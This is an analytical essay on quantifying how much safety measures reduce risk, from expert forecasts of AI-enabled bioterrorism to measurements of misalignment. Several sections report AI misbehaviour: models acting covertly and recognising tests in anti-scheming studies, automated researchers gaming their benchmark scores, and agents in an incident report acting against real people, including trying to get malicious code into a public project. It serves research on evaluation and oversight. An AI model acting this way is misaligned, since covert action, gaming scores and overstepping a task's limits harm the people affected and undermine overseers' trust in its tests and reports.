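The most direct attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a study of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. TIME reports that they answered between December 2024 and February 2025. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. All participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming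 that AI had reached various capabilities and, in some cases, that governments and companies had responded.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

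In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the package of measures removes 0.85 of those points, or 89%. The package also brings the risk close to 0.3% in a milder scenario, where AI enables 10% of non-experts to do the same.

The package in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* requires frontier models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and it requires DNA-synthesis companies in major economies to screen both orders and customers. The estimate of 85 basis points doesn't apply to a company that only adds a filter to its own model, because it assumes that nobody can download a comparable model without the filter. The wording also doesn't specify how strong the safeguards are, so an expert who pictures a filter that nobody can defeat will expect more from it than one who pictures the systems that the UK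 AI Security Institute has tested, all of which had a universal bypass.

Part of the 0.85-point reduction is in risk that doesn't come from AI, because order screening would also stop some attackers who don't need a model's help. The remaining 0.4% could consist of 0.2 points from such attackers and 0.2 points from AI. The package would then have removed 0.75 of AI's 0.95 points, or 79%, and a third of the risk that existed without AI.

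The 0.3% also includes some risk from dangerous AI, because experts gave that forecast without assuming whether AI would reach these capabilities. It therefore averages over futures in which AI does and futures in which it doesn't. Suppose an expert gives the influenza scenario a 10% chance and puts the risk there at 1.25%. For the overall forecast to be 0.3%, the risk in all other futures must be about 0.19%, because 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.19 is roughly 0.3. AI would then add 1.06 percentage points, rather than the 0.95 we get by subtracting 0.3 from 1.25. The correction is small here because most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but it would be large for a capability they thought likely by 2028.

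In the table, the experts' median risk is lower if AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza than if it does well on a virology troubleshooting test. This is hard to explain, because AI with the first capability would very probably also do well on the test, and would be far more dangerous than a model that merely passed it. Medians can produce odd orderings, and the two questions may have differed in their details, but the result suggests that experts were reacting to AI being dangerous in general more than working out how dangerous each capability would be. If so, their estimate of how much the measures reduce the risk may be no more precise.

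### What the medians hide

Subtracting one median from another doesn't show what the typical expert thinks a measure would achieve. The expert in the middle of one list of forecasts may be nowhere near the middle of the other. Here are three invented experts whose medians match the published ones:

| | Risk without the package | Risk with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
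| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.15% | 0.1 points |
| Expert C | 3.0% | 0.2% | 2.8 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The difference between the medians is 0.85 percentage points, even though two of the three experts think the package achieves almost nothing. Means avoid this mismatch because the difference between the mean risks always equals the mean reduction. Here the mean risk falls from 1.58% to 0.58%, a reduction of 1.0 point. But a single expert accounts for nearly all of that reduction, and forecasting researchers tend to prefer medians because one expert can affect a mean this much.

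The remedy is to calculate each person's own reduction and then take the median of those. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a similar method for a different question. It calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each respondent attributed to AI, then took the median, which was 67% if AI progress is rapid. But in the same survey, the statement that rapid progress would raise cybercrime losses by 52% matches the ratio of two medians, $70 billion and $46 billion.

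A median also doesn't show how far apart the forecasts are. In the Institute's later survey of 77 people, the middle half of the forecasts for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A measure that halves the risk would remove 0.25 basis points by the lower figure and 50 basis points by the higher one.

Such disagreement is normal in this field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts about AI came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The choice of whom to ask therefore matters about as much as how uncertain each expert is. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out that a survey of people at a "summit on existential security" will miss experts who would never attend one.

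### A forecast given a law is not the effect of the law

Even a perfectly accurate forecaster can give a misleading answer about a measure's effect. When asked for the risk if a screening law passes, they consider all the futures in which it passes. Those futures differ from the rest in other ways too, so the answer reflects those differences as well as the law's effect.

Suppose that a law cuts the yearly risk by a fifth wherever it passes. In half of all possible futures, governments are competent and the risk without the law is 0.6%. In the other half they are not, and it is 1.4%. Competent governments have an 80% chance of passing the law and the others a 20% chance. The average risk in futures with the law is then

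0.8 × 0.48% + 0.2 × 1.12% = 0.61%

and in futures without it

0.2 × 0.6% + 0.8 × 1.4% = 1.24%

The law seems to halve the risk but actually cuts it by a fifth. Most of the apparent benefit comes from competent governments, which would have had less risk anyway.

The error can also make a law that saves lives look harmful. If governments pass the law mainly because they are frightened, it might have the 80% chance of passing in the more dangerous futures. The risk is then 0.99% in futures with the law and 0.76% in those without it. Statisticians call this confounding, and trials avoid it through random assignment.

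It is unclear how much this affects the 2025 study. The Institute asked respondents to assume a capability and then say how their forecasts would change if the measures were in place. Some may have imagined adding the measures to an otherwise unchanged world, which is the comparison a funder needs. Others may have considered what sort of world would adopt closed weights and mandatory screening, and concluded that it would be a careful one. The Institute could have ruled out the second reading by telling respondents that a coin toss decided whether the law passed and that everything before the toss was the same.

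The problem is more serious when people use forecasts to argue for slowing AI down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 2% if it progresses slowly. These forecasts don't show that a slowdown would reduce the risk by eight percentage points, because the risk also depends on what causes the slowdown. A war that destroyed chip factories and an international agreement would both slow AI, but they would not leave the world equally safe. The Institute claims only that such questions "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds.

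### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Nobody can yet check a forecast about an epidemic in 2028, and a year without an epidemic would be only slight evidence for a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5%. So the best evidence about forecasters' accuracy comes from related questions whose answers become known.

Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group of novices would finish all three core tasks.

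| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well novices would do. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who do a task every day forget how hard it was to learn.

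Chance can't explain the error in the forecasts for the AI group. Four of its 77 members succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, below even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%. The internet group's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so either the superforecasters' forecast of 8% or the overall median forecast of 12% could have been right.

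For valuing a safeguard, though, the ratio between the groups matters more than either success rate, because it sets the ceiling on what withholding the AI's help can achieve. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3 and a ceiling of 25%. The superforecasters' imply 2.0 and 50%. The trial was too small to say which is closer to the truth, but the post-hoc estimate for the core tasks was 1.32, almost exactly what the virologists' medians imply. So the group with the worst forecasts may have been the best guide to the one quantity that a developer would want from them. (Dividing medians has the same flaw as subtracting them, so the typical virologist's own ratio may have been different.)

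The ranking of the groups is uncertain. None of the Institute's comparisons between groups reached statistical significance, and when it resampled the data to see how much the ranking depended on who was surveyed, the order stayed the same in a little over 75% of the samples. The Institute says forecasting skill may help more than specialist knowledge with questions like this one, but it does not draw a firm conclusion from a single noisy result.

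### How much did the result change their minds?

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing how the trial had turned out. 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts of the chance that novices could make a virus from start to finish fell by much more. That is reasonable if they think most of the outbreak risk comes from other sources. The survey's definition of "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, for example.

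The Institute also asked the forecasters how likely an outbreak would be, given different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of those with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. These figures lie close to a straight line, with each ten percentage points of novice success adding a little over 0.2 points of outbreak risk. The line gives a risk of about 0.2% at zero success, which is presumably the forecasters' estimate of the risk from accidents and from attackers who are not novices.

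Suppose a safeguard took novices from the 25% result back to 5%. By these forecasts, the risk would fall from 0.7% to 0.3%, a 57% reduction. The ceiling formula gives an 80% reduction for a fivefold uplift, because it counts only the risk from people whom AI helps. But 57% is probably too high, because forecasters may also take the trial result as a sign that AI is advancing quickly and helping skilled attackers, and a filter for novices would not undo all of that.

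They also didn't expect such a result. After they learned what happened in 2025, their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Their answers about 25% and 50% success therefore assume outcomes that most of them thought unlikely, and people have little practice at forecasting from such assumptions.

### Capabilities that arrived early

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI progress, expecting it to be slower than it was. Most participants in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. AI could probably also do another of the listed tasks, giving strong answers to long written questions about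 biological threats.

These mistakes make the forecasts difficult to correct because they are in opposite directions. Experts underestimated how well the models would do on tests and overestimated how well novices would do using them in a laboratory. An estimate of what a safeguard achieves depends on both, and nobody knows which mistake matters more. A funder therefore can't just scale the experts' numbers down, as they could if experts always overestimated danger.

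The early arrival also provides a rough test of the conditional forecasts. The median expert had said that the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. TIME combined the two findings in a headline suggesting that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Yet when the Institute surveyed the 77 people some months after the test result, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader and now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

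The gap between the two estimates could have causes other than poor forecasting. The panels differed, and developers had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. Experts may also have taken success on the test as a sign that everything else would be moving fast, and then found that it wasn't. Still, one group said the risk would be 1.5% once a condition was met, and a similar group put it at 0.3% after it was met, so the 0.4% forecast for a world with safeguards may be no more reliable. TIME reported that the Institute planned to question the original experts again, which would be a better comparison because the same people would be answering.

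### Surveys that ask about many measures

Most other surveys don't estimate the effect of a particular measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts published in June 2026, was designed to rank risks, but the experts also estimated the probability of catastrophe over five years, both with business as usual and with "pragmatic mitigations". The mean estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. These reductions are very large, around 900 basis points each, but they are for a much milder kind of catastrophe than in the surveys above, since $100 billion in losses was enough to count.

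The study defined the mitigations only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. Its designers kept the description short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a share of national income, would anchor people on a number they couldn't interpret. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured classifiers and another an international treaty, so the fall of nine or ten points can't be attributed to either.

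Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, and 25 of them answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Asked which single use of AI would most reduce those threats, nine (36%) chose surveillance and early warning for new pathogens, five (20%) chose screening DNA orders, and five chose speeding up medical countermeasures. The sample is small, but even a much larger vote wouldn't show how much each measure achieves. A measure that everybody thought was second best would get no votes, and the winner might be only slightly better than the rest.

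An older study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), collected ratings instead of votes. Its 76 specialists judged 27 measures against four kinds of risk and saw a wide range of them as both effective and feasible. That is encouraging for a regulator who wants to know whether anything would help, but much less useful to one who can afford only three of the 27, because a rating of "effective" has no unit and can't be divided by a cost.

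### When are such numbers good enough to use?

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defends relying on forecasts of this kind. It uses the results of an earlier tournament, in which 170 superforecasters and specialists estimated long-term risks and debated them in groups. It argues that these forecasts are the best that anyone can feasibly produce, without claiming that they are correct, and that people who prefer other numbers should have to explain why. This argument is fairly strong, because someone who refuses to use the forecasts still has to decide whether to support a screening law, and will be relying on their own guess, which nobody has examined.

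Even the best available estimate can be poor, and how accurate it needs to be depends on the decision. In the influenza scenario, cutting the risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average. If the experts were too optimistic by a factor of ten, it would still save at least 85. A measure that costs a few million dollars a year might be worth having in either case, so the forecast would be accurate enough. It would be much less useful if the measure cost billions, or if a funder had to choose between two measures whose estimates differed by a factor of two. The figure of 850 lives also applies only if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. To value the package before that happens, a funder would have to multiply by the chance that it will, and experts have a poor record of predicting when AI will reach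 such capabilities.

The estimate funders get can depend on which forecasters they trust. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the earlier tournament generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than specialists did. In the Active Site survey, the Institute looked separately at the most accurate forecasters. It scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers about what novices would do in a laboratory, and picked out the best 15, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median forecast of a large outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. But they disagreed nearly as much as everyone else, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

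Agreement is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. The 65 forecasters' estimates were much closer together the second time they answered. By then they had seen the trial's result, which was a good reason to converge, but they had also seen one another's forecasts. Forecasters who move towards the middle of a group just to be closer to the others narrow the range without adding evidence. An analyst who used the narrower range in a risk model would get a more confident estimate of what a safeguard achieves, partly because the forecasters had deferred to one another.

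## What can be measured when the danger is the model's own behaviour?

The risk models described so far concern people who misuse AI, but an AI system can also be dangerous through its own behaviour. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users didn't intend, and scheming if it also hides this from them.

Misalignment is harder to put into a risk model than misuse. Righetti could estimate the number of potential bioterrorists from how many people have the right training and how rare comparable crimes are. Nobody can count misaligned models in this way. A developer may run millions of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. Their failures wouldn't average out as the decisions of separate people do, so a year could bring no incidents or a great many. Test results are also less trustworthy, because a model that recognises a test may behave better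 in it than in ordinary use.

### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured the effect of training meant to reduce scheming. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues used "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a proxy for scheming. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. They then compared the models with and without this training on 26 evaluations, which contained more than 180 simulated situations unlike those in the training.

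After training, the rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Because the trained and untrained versions faced the same situations, this comparison is much cleaner than any that can be made for a law or a grant. But further red-teaming produced misbehaviour in the trained models.

The models also often wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. To see whether this affected their behaviour, Schoen and colleagues altered the reasoning and let the models continue from there. The models took covert actions less often when the altered reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it didn't. The researchers concluded that awareness of the tests might explain part of the fall in covert actions.

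A calculation can limit how large that part can be. Suppose the training changed only how often o3 suspected a test. Before training, o3 acted covertly in 13% of all runs, so its rate when it suspected nothing must have been at least 13%. For the overall rate to drop to 0.4%, the trained model could have suspected nothing in at most about 3% of runs (0.4 ÷ 13), and must have suspected a test in the other 97% or more. That is possible, since a model may not write down everything that influences it, but it seems unlikely.

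Even if awareness of being tested explains only part of the fall, the benefit could be much smaller in ordinary use than in tests. The table assumes that the untrained model never suspected a test and that the trained model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected one.

| Share of runs the trained model took for tests | Its rate of covert action in the other runs | Reduction in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
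| 0% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 94% |
| 90% | 4% | 69% |
| 97% | 13% | 0% |

The training still looks valuable in most of these cases. To choose between the rows, researchers would need to know how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

### How often do models recognise a test?

Counting how often a model mentions a test probably underestimates how often it detects one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models from four families and found an internal distinction between tests and ordinary use in all of them. A model won't necessarily act on this distinction, but its silence is poor evidence that it hasn't detected a test.

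The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the users and the results of another model's actions. To make the simulation more convincing, they copied the tools and instructions of a real coding assistant.

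On ordinary coding tasks this worked well. The best model could tell a simulated record from a real one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests when asked. An unusually sensitive task is itself a sign of a test, however realistic the details are. Souly and colleagues point out that this distorts the results less if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be just as likely to take them for tests there.

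The evaluation found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some conversations, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

Such percentages depend on how the testers count. The model running a Petri test can rewind the conversation and try a different approach if the tested model's replies show suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspicion appears in 30% of attempts and the model running the test rewinds up to twice. Suspicion will then appear at some point in 30% of the tests but in only 2.7% of the final versions (0.3³). Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between suspicion in the last version, in any version and on average across versions.

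The researchers' failure to find sabotage is only weak evidence that the models are safe. They note that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it, or only after a trigger that the tests didn't include. The rule of three can't put a useful limit on this risk, because it assumes that the tests resemble the situations that matter. A test also can't show that a safety measure helps if models never sabotage anything in that test even without the measure.

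### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Many milder failures are common enough to measure, and researchers have begun to automate the search for remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents work on ten of these failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, invented training methods and tested them on small open-weight models. Each trial took about half an hour on a single graphics processor.

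Chen and colleagues report that the best methods "mitigated" all ten failures. To measure this, they gave each failure three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed:

closed fraction = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a method raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which rewards methods that improve every score. Closing 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a geometric mean of 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark score gets an overall score of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability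 to follow instructions.

High scores on these benchmarks could just mean the agents had learned to beat them, so Chen and colleagues also used tests the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark. The selected methods also did better in nearly all the Petri conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

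A failure can count as mitigated even if most of it remains. In sycophancy runs that tested how much different parts of the system contributed, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The best benchmark scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of about 150 noisy results.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. Unlike the researchers, the agents could learn from each result and try again, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at research. Cost may matter more to a funder, since running an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150.

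In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more likely to recognise tests, which guards against one way of getting a misleadingly good score. But they chose the best set by its score on the same audit, so 65% may be too high.

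A monitor also found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from a cheating attempt, though the monitor may have missed some cheating.

They acknowledge that benchmarks and audits are proxies for behaviour in real use, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Agents also can't optimise against a failure that has no benchmark. To convert the results into a reduction in catastrophic risk, we would need to know how much each failure contributes to that risk, which a benchmark can't measure.

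### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A model may also score better on a safety benchmark because it is more capable, not safer. To test this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on a dozen tests, then calculated how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. For two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, the correlations were 79% and 62%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two alignment measures looked much like additional capability tests.

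"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" describes how developers can present gains in capability as progress on safety. The same confusion can inflate the estimated value of an intervention. If a new model is more capable and has also had better safety training, its higher score may have nothing to do with that training. Testing the same model with and without the training, as OpenAI and Apollo did, largely avoids this problem.

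Later work has found a less consistent relationship. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 with avoiding them). Knowledge had almost no relationship with resistance to jailbreaks (+0.08). In a larger sample of about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. The uncertainty is large, but these results don't support the idea that safety simply comes with capability.

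They also found that safety benchmarks can't replace one another. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell dangerous actions from safe ones. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent, and it would lose that safety as it became more capable.

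R-Judge has a different flaw because its main score, F1, can reward a model for calling every case dangerous. F1 combines the share of dangerous cases that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the cases are dangerous, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A safety measure that made a model answer "unsafe" every time could therefore raise the model's score while leaving it unable to tell dangerous cases from safe ones.

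*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 kinds of behaviour in a single framework and found that they share a general factor, so models that do well on one tend to do well on others. If this is right, evidence that an intervention reduces one kind of failure is some evidence that it reduces others. Wang and colleagues, however, found only weak correlations between their benchmarks, typically about 0.22, and had too few models to identify a common factor. The results may differ partly because tests within one framework share a format and grading method. Until someone settles this, it is safer to assume that a gain on one kind of failure applies only to that kind.

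### Incidents as frequency data

Records of what agents have done on the real internet avoid some of the problems of simulated tests. AISI's *Incident Report* is unusually useful because it includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access deliberately provided and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

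| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate of 8% depends heavily on which models AISI happened to run most often. The intervals are also too narrow, because they assume independent runs. Most of the 19 actions AISI catalogued came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind.

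Events this common can be studied in a trial. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a fall from 8% to 4% would take about 550 runs with a safety measure and 550 without it, whereas detecting a halving of the yearly epidemic risk would take some 15,600 years in each arm. With Mythos 5 alone, detecting a halving from 21% would take only about 185 runs in each arm. The trial would have to be larger if the runs could influence one another. With groups of ten runs and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the standard correction would multiply the number of runs needed by 2.8. A trial that kept the agents from communicating would need fewer runs.

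The obvious trial would be to repeat the challenge with the classifiers on, but even that wouldn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI also can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that thinks nobody real will suffer may do things it would otherwise avoid, so awareness of a test can make a model look more dangerous as well as less.

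The hardest step is estimating how often these events would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose that agents attempt a million comparable tasks a year, and a safety measure cuts the rate of unsanctioned action from 8% to 4%, preventing 40,000 events. If one in a billion such events would lead to a catastrophe, the measure lowers the yearly risk by 0.4 basis points. If one in ten million would, it lowers the risk by 40 basis points. No trial of ordinary size could distinguish between these possibilities. The measure might also fail to prevent the events most likely to lead to a catastrophe. AISI concludes that its agents were trying to complete the task they had been set, so a measure that made agents respect the limits of a task might do little about a model with a hidden aim.

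### What nuclear regulators do with near misses

Nuclear regulators also need to estimate the risk of accidents that almost never happen, and they have a method for learning from near misses. The American regulator, the NRC, has used it since 1979. Its analysts look for events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. For each event, they calculate the probability that the remaining protections would have failed too, and they call the event a "precursor" if that probability is at least one in a million.

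Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside power supply. Each of its two backup generators has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the operators have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000, so the event is a precursor. If one generator were already out for repair, the probability would be 1 in 1,000. Analysts can use the same calculation to estimate how much a safety measure reduces risk. For example, adding a third generator as reliable as the others would cut the risk from this event by 99%.

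Analysts can then add up the probabilities from all the precursors, and a few events usually account for most of the total. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing 37 of the other 72 would halve the number of precursors but remove only about 18% of the risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Of the 63,005 events and conditions evaluated between 1969 and 2005, 262 exceeded the threshold, and three had a probability of core damage above one in ten.

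Counting AI incidents can mislead, because an intervention that halves their number may prevent mostly trivial ones. A better estimate would weight each incident by how close it came to disaster, but that requires estimating how likely the remaining protections were to fail. In AISI's most serious case, the main protection was a human reviewer who refused to approve the malicious code. Researchers could estimate how often reviewers catch such code by testing them with harmless imitations. They have no comparable way to estimate the chance that a compromised software project would lead to a catastrophe.

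*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method is hard to transfer. Engineers can divide a power system into parts, measure how often each part fails and combine the results, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also find unanticipated ways around its protections. Its behaviour can change with each release, so a probability calculated from last year's incidents may be wrong for this year's model. Nuclear analysts can also compare their theoretical models with operating experience, and the NRC lists a partial check of this kind among the programme's aims. Theoretical models of AI risk that could be checked this way barely exist.

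Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as bands that each span a factor of ten, when there is too little data for a precise figure. These estimates would be less precise than the nuclear calculations, but people could still compare them.

### What stands behind "very low"

AI developers mostly give their overall judgement of misalignment risk in words. Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In June 2026 it rated the alignment risk from Claude Sonnet 5 as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The following month it reported no new concerning alignment properties in Claude Opus 5 and referred to its earlier "very low" rating of Fable 5.

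The numbers used in these judgements are mainly the results of particular tests. In its February risk report, Anthropic bases its assessment of sabotage on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and the findings of its alignment tests. It doesn't multiply these into a probability of catastrophe, and even the August formula mentioned earlier describes most of its factors in words rather than numbers.

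A verbal rating can stay the same while the risk changes a great deal. If "very low" covered everything from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a measure could remove 99% of the risk without changing the rating. Increases can go unnoticed for the same reason. thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. In its phrase for Sonnet 5, Anthropic acknowledges an increase but doesn't say whether the risk rose by a tenth or fiftyfold. Rating bands that each spanned a factor of ten would still hide the benefit of most individual safety measures, but they would reveal a fiftyfold increase.

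## How much does one measure add when others are already in place?

A new safety measure is always added to existing ones. An AI developer may already have a classifier, companies that make DNA may screen orders, and governments may stockpile medicines. How much risk the new measure removes depends on how much risk the others leave.

In the invented example given earlier for the uplift model, a safeguard cut expected successes from 0.86 to 0.18 a year. Suppose a government also prepares a medical response that halves the damage from each success. In the table, one unit of harm is the damage from one success without the medical response.

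| Measures in place | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| Medical response only | 0.43 |
| Safeguard only | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.09 |

The response removes 0.43 units of harm a year if it comes first, but only 0.09 if the safeguard is already in place, because there is much less harm left to halve. The safeguard removes 0.68 units if it comes first and 0.34 if it comes second. In either order, the two measures together remove 0.77 of the original 0.86 units. If the developer and the government each reported the larger figure for their own measure, they would together claim 1.11 units, more than existed to begin with.

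The percentage reductions don't depend on the order here, because the two measures act on different quantities in the risk model. The safeguard removes 79% of the remaining harm and the response removes half, whichever is counted first. When measures overlap, the percentages do depend on the order. For example, a second filter that blocks the same requests as the first removes no further harm.

Some measures only work together. A filter does little if anyone can download the model and remove the filter, and keeping the model's weights secret does little if the model answers every question people ask it on the developer's website. If neither measure reduces risk alone but together they remove 0.68 units of risk, whichever is added second appears to remove all 0.68.

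### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley values mentioned earlier, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, avoid the choice of an order. With two measures there are two orders to average over, so the safeguard gets (0.68 + 0.34) / 2 = 0.51 units and the response gets (0.43 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.26. These add up to the total of 0.77. For n measures, the value of measure i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

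The sum runs over every set S of the other measures, including the empty set. |S| is the number of measures in the set, and v(S) is the harm they remove together. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the measures in S come before measure i.

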